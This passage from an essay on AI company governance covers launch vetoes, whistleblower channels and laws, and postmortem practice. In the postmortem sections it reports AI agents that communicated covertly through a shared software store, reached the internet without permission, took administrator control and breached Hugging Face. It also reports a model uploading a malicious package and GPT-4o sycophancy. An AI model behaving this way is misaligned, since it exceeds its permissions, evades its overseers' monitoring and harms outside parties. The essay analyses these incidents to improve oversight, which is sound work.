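With these numbers, individual vetoes are worthwhile only if a faulty launch is more than about four times as harmful as wrongly blocking a sound one. That is probably true of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but probably not of a chatbot whose only fault is being slightly annoying.

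The calculation also assumes that a veto doesn't change how people behave. A decision-maker may start to treat the lack of a veto as approval, so that nobody feels fully responsible for the launch. A reviewer may trade the veto for an unrelated favour, or not reply at all. The State Department's *General Processing* (2023) rules address this last problem by letting the office in charge take a matter to a final decision without waiting for an office that is delaying it. OpenAI's rule against "filibustering" by its advisory group has a similar purpose.

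Veto-holders also come under pressure. Morton Thiokol effectively had a veto over the Challenger launch, and its managers gave it up within hours. A narrow veto is easier to defend, for example one that lets the head of security stop a test whose monitoring isn't working. Anthropic's board and trust have a similarly narrow veto over decisions that rely heavily on the marginal-risk argument.

### "Disagree and commit"

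Many technology companies expect staff who disagree with a decision to argue against it and then, if they lose, to help make it work. Amazon calls this "disagree and commit". Similarly, someone at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who files a differing professional opinion must still carry out the work that follows from the final decision.

Teams need people to help carry out decisions they argued against, because a team can't function if everyone who loses an argument stops working or reopens it every week. This expectation can also make objecting easier, since colleagues know that a person who disagrees will still help afterwards.

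Managers can use the phrase "disagree and commit" to end an argument before anybody has answered the objection. The phrase suits decisions that a company can reverse. In a letter to shareholders published in 2017, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, gave the example of a television show. He had doubts about it, but he was the one who committed, and he let his team go ahead. A company can cancel a show, or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a model that other people have downloaded.

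At an AI company, committing to a decision should require an objector to do the assigned work, but not to sign a statement they believe is false or ignore new evidence. The objector is often the person most likely to recognise the fault if it appears after release, so the company should ask them to watch for it.

### When the launch is days away

An objection may come days or even hours before a launch. A duty to reply within 30 days is then nearly worthless, and so is a panel that takes three weeks. The deadline should depend on the launch, so that the company doesn't release the model until there is an adequate reply. The person who wants to launch then has a reason to get that reply quickly.

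Three earlier cases suggest which powers might have helped:

| Power | Challenger, about 15 hours before launch | GPT-4o update, final checks | OpenAI monitoring emails, months before the breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Written reply | Little help, as managers already had arguments for launching | Possibly, by making someone explain why good user ratings answered a worry about flattery | Only if someone could reject "we have a deadline" as an answer |
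| Automatic escalation | Probably, because the top officials had heard nothing about the temperature limit | Unclear, because nobody has said who approved the update | Possibly, if it went to the board |
| Three-day delay | Probably, as such cold was unusual for Florida | Probably, as testers could have run a few hundred prompts | Little, because the problem needed new security measures |
| Veto | Thiokol gave it up | Only if testers had dared to use it on a hunch | Probably, if a security officer had held it |

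These are guesses made with hindsight, and it is easy to imagine a delay working when we already know what it would have found. Still, the short delay looks most useful when the evidence is weak but somebody could quickly improve it. Escalation is most useful when the decision-maker doesn't know about the problem. The monitoring emails are different because top executives had already read and answered them, and there was time for even a slow independent panel to review the answer.

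For most launches, a company could reasonably require a reply before release, escalate automatically if the reply doesn't address the claim, and delay the launch once, for three days, if two people ask for it. It would need an exception for urgent fixes, since delaying a security patch can be more dangerous than releasing it. To keep the exception from becoming routine, anyone who uses it should give a written reason the same day, and the board should see how often each person uses it.

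## Reporting channels and legal protection outside the launch review

An employee whose objection is rejected or ignored in the launch review can still use the company's reporting channel or go to a regulator. How much either helps depends mostly on what the employee is reporting.

A hypothetical AI company's published safety framework requires it to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. An engineer discovers that the company released a model without running the test, and so has noncompliance to report. An analyst has an objection to the next model rather than noncompliance to report. The company did test that model, which completed 42% of the steps, and the launch memo called this safely below the 50% threshold. The analyst thinks the graders missed partial successes and estimates a 30% chance that the model is really over the threshold.

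### Anthropic: a channel for broken rules

Anthropic's noncompliance policy, published in December 2025 and revised in February 2026, covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies.

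To report a breach under the policy, an employee has to send an email or use an anonymous hotline run by an outside company. An informal conversation does not count as a report, so staff can ask whether something is a breach without starting an investigation. But an engineer who mentions the skipped test to a manager over lunch may wrongly believe they have reported it.

In the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's behaviour. The officer also approves launches between Risk Reports, so the engineer could be reporting a lapse to the person who approved the model. It would be safer to send any report about a launch to someone who had no part in approving it. The board gets quarterly updates, which may help directors notice a pattern but could arrive long after the release.

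Anthropic forbids retaliation and treats an internal report of noncompliance as legally protected. AIWI wasn't sure which law provided this protection and planned to find out. It welcomed Anthropic's promise to check compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, which it called a first for a leading AI company.

The analyst has fewer options. Besides the channel for policy violations, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The analyst could post in the forum, but Anthropic describes only the channel for policy violations as anonymous.

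### OpenAI: a wider channel with two procedures

OpenAI (2026) accepts a much wider range of concerns under its Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January 2026. Anyone who works for the company can use the policy, including interns and contractors. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI Safety Concerns", which are good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm people. Examples of these include gaps in launch processes and insufficient safeguards, so both the engineer and the analyst could use the policy.

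An engineer who reports a skipped test to OpenAI may get a formal investigation only if someone skipped it on purpose, which the engineer may have no way of knowing. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, then gathers documents and interviews people, and normally gives an update within 30 days. OpenAI also lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern, and it states that its review of those concerns is not a formal investigation.

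In the analyst's case, OpenAI's Compliance team would consult experts and consider whether the right people were making the decision and had enough information. It could then close the matter or escalate it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. This would help if a manager had cut the analyst's doubts from the Capabilities Report, much as the warning about Challenger's seals never reached the top officials. It would help much less if the advisory group had read the doubts and dismissed them for a bad reason. Compliance would tell the analyst when the review was over, but OpenAI promises to share outcomes only "to the extent appropriate".

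OpenAI also asks staff to reflect before they escalate. If people made a decision with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The advice is reasonable, but the analyst's complaint is that the reasoning was unsound.

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because someone used the policy, or to discourage people from raising concerns. The definition includes subtle forms, such as repeatedly isolating a person, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to manage people who have complained, but objectors at the US nuclear regulator reported poor performance reviews more often than any other consequence, and it is hard to prove that such a review is dishonest.

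OpenAI staff can go to outside authorities without telling the company first. The company still prohibits them from revealing trade secrets except through legally protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026), so talking to a journalist is much riskier than talking to a regulator.

### Independent assessments and companies' responses

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. AIWI had reviewed the three-page 2024 version with outside experts and made 13 recommendations. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so the review may not have caused the changes.

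The new policy still had no appeal process and no figures on how well the system works. It also did not establish that the promises against retaliation are legally enforceable beyond what the law already requires. AIWI praised OpenAI's two-day and 30-day targets, but OpenAI sets them only for misconduct reports, so the analyst would have no deadline to rely on.

In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. A month earlier it had said the same of Mistral, and that some of these companies had published fragments. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI reported having a private policy and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy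 as an example of progress. Google therefore seems to have disclosed something about its policy, but not enough to satisfy AIWI.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on governance and accountability. The highest grade was a B, and four companies got an F. These grades cover more than whistleblowing, so they are only a rough guide to how safe it is to report a concern.

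A published policy also doesn't help staff who don't know about it. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many of the current and former AI company insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to AIWI's survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. AIWI campaigns for better policies and hasn't said how it chose the people it spoke to, so these findings show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

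### Whether internal reporting systems help

Stubben and Welch (2020) provide some of the best evidence on internal reporting systems, based on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. According to AIWI's account of the study, firms with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower.

It is encouraging that firms with more reports get fewer fines. If they received more reports because they had more problems, they should also get more fines. The result fits the idea that a busy hotline is a sign that staff trust it and that managers fix problems early. An AI company's board should therefore not be reassured to hear that the hotline received no reports this quarter.

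But the study doesn't show that setting up a hotline prevents lawsuits. Well-run firms may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. A firm might also avoid a lawsuit by settling a complaint quietly without fixing its cause. The study's outcomes, fines and lawsuits, mostly follow from breaking the law. A model can meet every legal requirement and still be dangerous, so the study is much more relevant to the engineer than to the analyst.

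Reporting internally can also be risky. According to figures AIWI cites, 75% of people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first tried to resolve the matter internally, and people who first reported internally made up 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as people who went straight to the agency (95/75 divided by 5/25), but the real ratio could be quite different. Some difference is to be expected, because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

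For this reason, AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. This is good advice for the engineer, whose evidence will still be available next month, but the analyst wants three days of regrading before a launch, and only people inside the company can grant that in time.

### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53 gives the engineer a fairly strong position. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework required the test, skipping it broke the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

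The law protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a model escapes control or someone steals its weights. A covered employee can report either of two things:

- a violation of the law
- a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds.

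The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own boss or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee who tells their boss could therefore be legally protected in California, even though that conversation doesn't count as a report under Anthropic's policy.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the protection for internal reports but criticised the narrow definition of a covered employee. This limit matters more for someone who sees a danger but no violation than for the engineer, because employees outside the definition can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. A product designer with the analyst's doubts would have no protection under SB 53 itself.

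Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and actions, and every quarter it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly promise the monthly or quarterly updates, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

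If a company punishes a covered employee, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. But the law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't delay a launch. If the analyst reported a week before the launch, the first monthly update could come three weeks after the launch.

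Illinois copied most of this in SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition of a covered employee and the same anonymous process and updates. The act does not require companies to follow a safety framework until 2028, so skipping a test in 2027 might not violate it. It creates no private right to sue over violations, but it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting them in good faith, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

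The Illinois act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports made under section 30 from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Unless another exemption applies, an employee's report to the state might not be confidential.

New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists no section on whistleblowers, but the act requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The engineer could therefore probably rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which now also covers former employees and some contractors, according to JD Supra. That law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger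 to the public, so the analyst would face much the same question as in California.

### Federal and European protection

As introduced in May 2025, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to people across the United States who report lawbreaking or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. AIWI reported in late January 2026 that the bill had not become law. Existing federal law has a serious gap. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer and not to the SEC.

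The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, including employees, contractors, job applicants and former employees. Companies must give them feedback within three months. OpenAI says in its EU appendix that it also protects reports of potential breaches when the law's requirements are unclear. This could help the analyst, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a sufficiently careless reading of a test might not meet that requirement. But an analyst who works in San Francisco may not be able to rely on European protection.

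The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to covering objections themselves. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include staff being able to challenge decisions about severe risks, staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use. Other examples are telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who informs the authorities. These are only examples, and a company can sign the code without giving staff who object a right to a reply.

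### What the engineer and the analyst can use

| Channel | Engineer: the company skipped a required test | Analyst: the company read a completed test too optimistically |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance policy | Covered | Not covered, unless the reading also broke a rule |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Investigation if the breach was intentional, otherwise probably a review | Review of who decided and what they knew |
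| California | Protected | Protected only if the analyst can point to a specific and substantial danger or a violation |
| Illinois | Probably from 2028 | Same test as California, from 2027 |
| New York | Probably protected under general law from 2027 | Only if there is a substantial and specific danger |
| EU directive | Protected if the omission may breach the AI Act | Possibly, if the reading was careless enough to breach it |

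Employees have the least protection when they believe that the company ran every required test and reported the results honestly but drew the wrong conclusion about a serious, uncertain danger. Suppose that releasing a model over the threshold has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the chance that this model is over the threshold is 30%, as the analyst estimates, the chance of an attack is 3 in 10,000 and the expected loss is three lives. That would easily justify three days of regrading, but a lawyer might struggle to argue that this is a specific and substantial danger.

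The analyst could instead argue that the company misled the public, since California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception is sensible, because companies would otherwise be afraid to publish any judgement. It also means that the ban doesn't cover most honest disagreements about evidence.

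A company could close much of this gap by committing in its published framework to answer objections before release. Ignoring the analyst would then be a breach, just as skipping a test is. The analyst could report the breach through a noncompliance hotline and to California's attorney general, who would not need to decide whether 42% was the right score. An investigator could check whether a reply exists as easily as whether someone ran a test. The analyst would still find it hard to challenge a bad reply, and company lawyers may resist making another promise that a regulator can enforce.

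## How postmortems can preserve dissent

After a launch goes wrong, most people at the company learn what happened from the postmortem. If it leaves out a tester's objection, the next team will think nobody saw the problem coming. If it makes the objection sound clearer than it was, the next team will think the problem was obvious and that they would never miss it themselves.

### What blameless postmortems leave out

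Many software companies write "blameless" postmortems, which explain how an incident happened without accusing anyone. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in a 2012 post, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. Engineers who had contributed to an outage gave a detailed account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed, and Etsy promised not to punish them for it. An engineer who expects punishment will hide details, and the company then can't fix the cause.

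John Lunney and Sue Lueder describe Google's blameless postmortems in a chapter of the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. They ask writers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This works well when an engineer typed the wrong command, but less well when someone overrode an objection, because the most important thing to find out then is what information the decision-maker had.

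An example from Lunney and Lueder accidentally shows how blameless wording can remove evidence from a complaint. In the version they label as finger-pointing, an engineer complains that a system has been "breaking weekly for the last three quarters" and threatens to rewrite it. In their blameless version, the engineer politely suggests that a rewrite might stop the alerts. The second version is kinder, but it omits the most useful fact in the complaint, which is the nine months of weekly failures.

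Writers can remove an accusation and keep the warning. Take the hypothetical tester who thought there was a 30% chance that a model update would reinforce users' false beliefs. Suppose the head of product had refused the three-day delay and the fault had then appeared. "The head of product ignored a clear warning" would be an accusation, and also inaccurate, since the warning was uncertain and the head of product replied to it. "The standard tests did not detect the fault" would be true, but nobody reading it would learn that the tester existed. A timeline avoids both problems:

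| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 14:10 | A tester tells the head of product that the update endorsed a false belief in 6 of 20 long conversations, against 1 of 20 for the current model. The tester puts the chance of a fault at 30% and asks for three days of tests. |
| Thursday, 17:30 | The author of the launch memo puts the chance at 2%, because the update did as well as the current model on the standard tests. |
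| Friday, 09:15 | The head of product declines the delay, writing that 20 conversations are too few to outweigh the standard tests. |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The company releases the update. |
| The following Monday | Graders find the fault in 12% of relevant long conversations. |

This shows that the head of product had a reason, though a weak one if the standard tests contained no long conversations. The company can fix that gap without calling anyone careless. The timeline gives only roles, and the name of whoever overrode the objection stays in the dissent record.

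Even if a postmortem names only roles, everyone at a small company knows who the head of product is. It is also harder to promise immunity to an executive who keeps dismissing good evidence than to a tired engineer who made a mistake. The company should probably judge the executive outside the postmortem, on all of their overrides and not only the one that failed.

### Disagreement inside official reports

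The people who investigate an accident can disagree too, and a report that everybody must sign tends to hide this. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission on the Challenger accident, wrote his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it he reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

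Feynman had to fight to get his appendix published as he wrote it. According to his 1988 memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, the commission's chair wanted to add a tenth recommendation, that the government and the nation should keep supporting NASA. Feynman thought this was unrelated to the investigation. He asked the chair to take his signature off the report unless the commission dropped the recommendation and printed his text unchanged. As a compromise, the commission printed the appendix and turned the tenth recommendation into a "concluding thought" with softer wording.

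This is Feynman's own account, but it shows how much depended on his signature. A Nobel laureate who refused to sign would have embarrassed the commission, whereas a tester at an AI company usually has nothing to refuse to sign. The commission also put the appendix in a second volume, so anyone who read only the main report missed the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

Brigadier General Duane Deal, a member of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, agreed with its August 2003 report but added a supplement to the second volume that October. He thought that some of the board's "observations", including several about quality inspections, should have been formal recommendations, because NASA had a record of ignoring even recommendations. He agreed with his colleagues about the cause of the accident, so a record of who signed the report would not have shown his objection.

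Members of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) vote on the findings and probable cause of an accident, and any member can attach a concurring or dissenting statement to the report. In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. The NTSB found that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots, but it could not determine how much this had contributed to the crash, and it left fatigue out of the probable cause. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the board, wrote separately that fatigue was a contributing factor. Two other members, Christopher Hart and Robert Sumwalt, thought the evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. Readers can therefore see exactly what the members disagreed about, much as readers of the Iraq estimate could see which claim the Energy Department disputed.

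An AI company would do best to copy the NTSB and make separate statements by investigators routine. But these statements record disagreements about what to conclude afterwards, so a company could adopt the practice and still publish a postmortem that never mentions the tester who objected before the launch.

### What three AI postmortems reveal about earlier warnings

To learn what happened to dissent, readers can check whether a postmortem records staff warnings about the problem and the responses to them. Three accounts from AI companies differ considerably on this.

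In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI disclosed the testers' unease and its reason for overriding them. It also said staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The software developer Simon Willison, who had found the company's first statement thin, thought the longer one resembled "a good outage postmortem".

OpenAI's postmortem omits what the testers wrote, when they wrote it, who received it and any reply. OpenAI could have shown how plainly the testers identified sycophancy by quoting two or three of the original messages without names.

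OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives far more precise dates. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone.

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, which were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision. On July 5, after the software store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline and repaired it, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI,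 the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

The June entry is close to the right form, since it includes the warning, the people who received it and their answer. It lacks only their reason. On-call staff may see alarming network activity in hacking tests every week, in which case their advice was sensible, or they may have been reluctant to interrupt an important test. These explanations call for different remedies. The May entry records that people noticed the behaviour six weeks before the breakout, but nothing about what followed. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a broader version of this complaint, writing that the company had included essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

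OpenAI's section on events before the incident also leaves out the emails about weak monitoring that the Times reported a month later. The company conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

The outside review did not examine what happened to the May observation. According to METR's description of the review's scope, reposted by beSpacific (2026), two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying how the models behaved between July 7 and July 13. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process were out of scope.

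Of the three, Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents best explains why a decision had looked reasonable. In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. For the first, it used some early training exercises meant to teach respect for boundaries, for instance by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It left those exercises out of the second version, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy.

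Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. After further experiments, the company is reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

In explaining this choice, Anthropic does not say whether anyone had argued for the first version. If someone did, the company could check how it weighed their reasons. Otherwise, better tests would probably have helped more than a better procedure for objections.

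| Postmortem | Had staff noticed or warned? | Who received the warning? | What was the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Yes, testers felt uneasy | Not stated | Launch, because users liked the model |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, May | Yes, a team saw the behaviour | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, June | Yes, after an automatic alert | On-call staff | No need to stop, with no reason given |
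| Anthropic, choice of Mythos 5 version | Not stated, though tests showed a small decline | Not stated | Reasons for the choice, but no reply to an objector |

Anthropic also publicly changed its view of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour misaligned, and that it should not have made such strong claims earlier. It wrote that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, but it did not set out their positions. Separate statements like the NTSB's would have been a good way to record those disagreements. METR is also investigating the incidents, and Anthropic's staff are allowed to share confidential information with it, so anyone who had doubts about Mythos 5 can tell somebody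 outside the company.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

When a postmortem includes a warning, people who know how the launch ended can't easily judge how strong the warning was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chance of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after Fischhoff told each group that a different one of the outcomes had really happened.

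The students all read the same account of the war. On average, those who didn't know how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance and a Gurkha victory 21%. Students who believed the British had won gave that outcome 57%, and students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%. The same account can't have made both outcomes obvious.

Fischhoff also found that students still gave inflated estimates when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, so telling reviewers to ignore what happened isn't enough. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought were relevant. After a failure, one odd transcript can seem like the most important item in a launch file, though a reasonable reader might have skimmed past it a week earlier.

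Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that several former employees said they were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Fischhoff's results are a reason to give that reaction little weight. But five people also told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Dated copies of those warnings and the replies would be much stronger evidence than anyone's memory of having expected trouble.

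Outcome bias, a separate problem, is judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the risks are known. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey ran five studies in which students rated other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor operated on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students had all the information the doctor had, and the descriptions they read differed only in whether the man recovered or died.

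Students rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the patient died. Across the studies, bad outcomes also made students think the decision-maker was less competent, or made them less willing to let that person decide for them. The students the researchers asked generally agreed that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but they had let outcomes affect their own.

The participants were students reading about strangers, and reviewers with a full record of the dissent may do better. But reviewers at a company also have stronger motives to judge unfairly. After a failure, the objector's friends want vindication and the launch team wants excuses. Outcome bias probably does more damage after a success, because recklessly overriding an objection looks like good judgement when the launch happens to go well.

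Hindsight can also make new safeguards look better than they are. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but an incident is much easier to catch once it has been studied, and readers also need to know how often the system would have raised false alarms. Anthropic is more forthcoming about this. Its filters for hacking would have blocked its three main incidents, but it doesn't use them in hacking tests because they flag too much.

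### Counting the false alarms

Objections can have the same weakness as those filters. Suppose a company makes 40 launches in a year. Staff object to 30 of them, and four launches go badly:

| | Went badly | Went well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone objected | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Nobody objected | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Staff had warned the company before all four of its failed launches, and a journalist could truthfully write that. But staff had objected to 30 launches, of which only those four (13%) failed, and the decision-maker had no way of knowing beforehand which warnings would be followed by a failure. Even if staff had chosen 30 launches at random, there would be a 30% chance that all four failures were among them.

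If a delay always prevented a failure, delaying all 30 launches would prevent four failures. That would be worthwhile only if a failure did more than 7.5 times as much harm as a delay (30 ÷ 4). If a delay prevented only half of the failures, the threshold would be 15. Delaying all 40 launches regardless of objections would raise the threshold from 7.5 to 10, so an objection at this company contains some information, but not a lot.

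Recording how likely objectors think failure is, not just whether they object, could make a company much better at choosing which launches to delay. Suppose people objected to 30 launches, four of which failed. In 10 of the 30 cases the objector had put the chance of failure at 20% or more, and three of the four failures were among those 10. Delaying only those 10 launches would be worthwhile if a failure did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a delay. Delaying the other 20 would be worthwhile only if a failure did more than 20 times as much harm.

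It would also be wrong to call the other 26 objections mistakes. A launch with a one in eight chance of failing will usually go well, but someone who asked for more tests beforehand may still have been right to ask.

### Scoring two forecasts

Percentages also allow a company to score its forecasters. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The tester's 30% and the memo author's 2% would score as follows:

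| | A fault appears | No fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 | 0.30² = 0.09 |
| Author of the memo, 2% | (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 | 0.02² = 0.0004 |

The tester scores better than the author if the fault appears and worse if it doesn't, but the better score doesn't show who is the better forecaster. If the tester's 30% forecast was exactly right, there was a 70% chance that no fault would appear and the author would score better with a forecast that was far too low.

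A fault would be stronger evidence, since it is 15 times as likely if the chance is 30% than if it is 2%. But people mostly compare forecasts after something has gone wrong, when the higher forecast always looks more accurate. A tester who predicted a 99% chance of disaster before every launch would look the most accurate in every postmortem.

Suppose instead that the company scores both people on all 40 launches, and the tester said 30% and the author 2% every time. With four failures, the tester's average score is 0.13 and the author's is about 0.096. The author therefore has the better record over the year, despite scoring worse in all four postmortems. Someone who said 10% every time would beat them both, with 0.09.

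The Brier score doesn't take costs into account, however. Suppose again that a delay always prevents a failure and that a failure costs 20 times as much as a delay, so a delay is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 5%. Acting on the tester's forecasts would mean 40 delays and no failures, while acting on the author's would mean no delays and four failures, which cost as much as 80 delays. The tester therefore gave more useful advice despite having the worse score. A company should look at both the scores and the total costs before deciding whose warnings to trust, and it should wait until it has several dozen forecasts.

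When the company heeds a tester's warning by running an extra test, it can score the tester's forecast against the result. Without these scores, the tester's record would include only the objections that managers rejected.

### What a company should require

Every postmortem should have to include a search for earlier warnings by someone from outside the launch team. That person should go through the dissent records, test reports, dismissed alerts and launch discussions from, say, the previous six months, and ask everyone who tested the model. The postmortem should include each relevant warning with its date, recipient and reply. If the search finds nothing, the writers should say so and list the sources checked, so that a tester who did object can point out the gap.

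Searching the messages about one launch is a small job by the standards of these investigations. There might be a few thousand messages, whereas Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for similar incidents. OpenAI is building a procedure for escalating misbehaviour that a monitor or an employee notices. If OpenAI logs what staff report, the search will be even easier.

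Whoever searches for earlier objections should also count the ones that turned out to be irrelevant. If staff raised 12 independent objections to a launch, and each had a 5% chance of resembling whatever went wrong, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked like a prediction. The postmortem should also quote objections in their original words, because a paraphrase written after the incident will tend to drift towards what happened.

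The objector should have a right to check the postmortem before the company circulates it. The international rules for aviation accident investigation are a good model. They let countries with a stake in an investigation comment on the draft report, and the investigators must either amend it or, if the commenting country wishes, attach the comments. An objector could similarly correct the description of their objection or add a statement of up to 300 words. The person who overrode the objection needs the same right, since they may remember a reason that nobody wrote down. Neither should be able to block publication. If the objector wants to stay anonymous, a trusted recipient can pass the text on to them.

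Finally, the company should **review some launches that went well**, choosing them at random and using the same template. If it has four failures a year, it could manage to review four successes as well. Without them, it can't tell whether a missing test or a hurried reply contributed to a failure or is normal for its launches. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to systematically log incidents of agents misbehaving and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. Such a log would miss launches where staff objected and nothing went wrong, so the company would need to add those itself.

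To reduce outcome bias, two reviewers could read each file only up to the moment of launch and rate the decision before learning how it turned out. People inside the company will already have heard about any serious failure, so outside reviewers would have to rate those cases. Reviewers should also get a mix of successes and failures, because a reviewer who receives only one file will guess that something went wrong.
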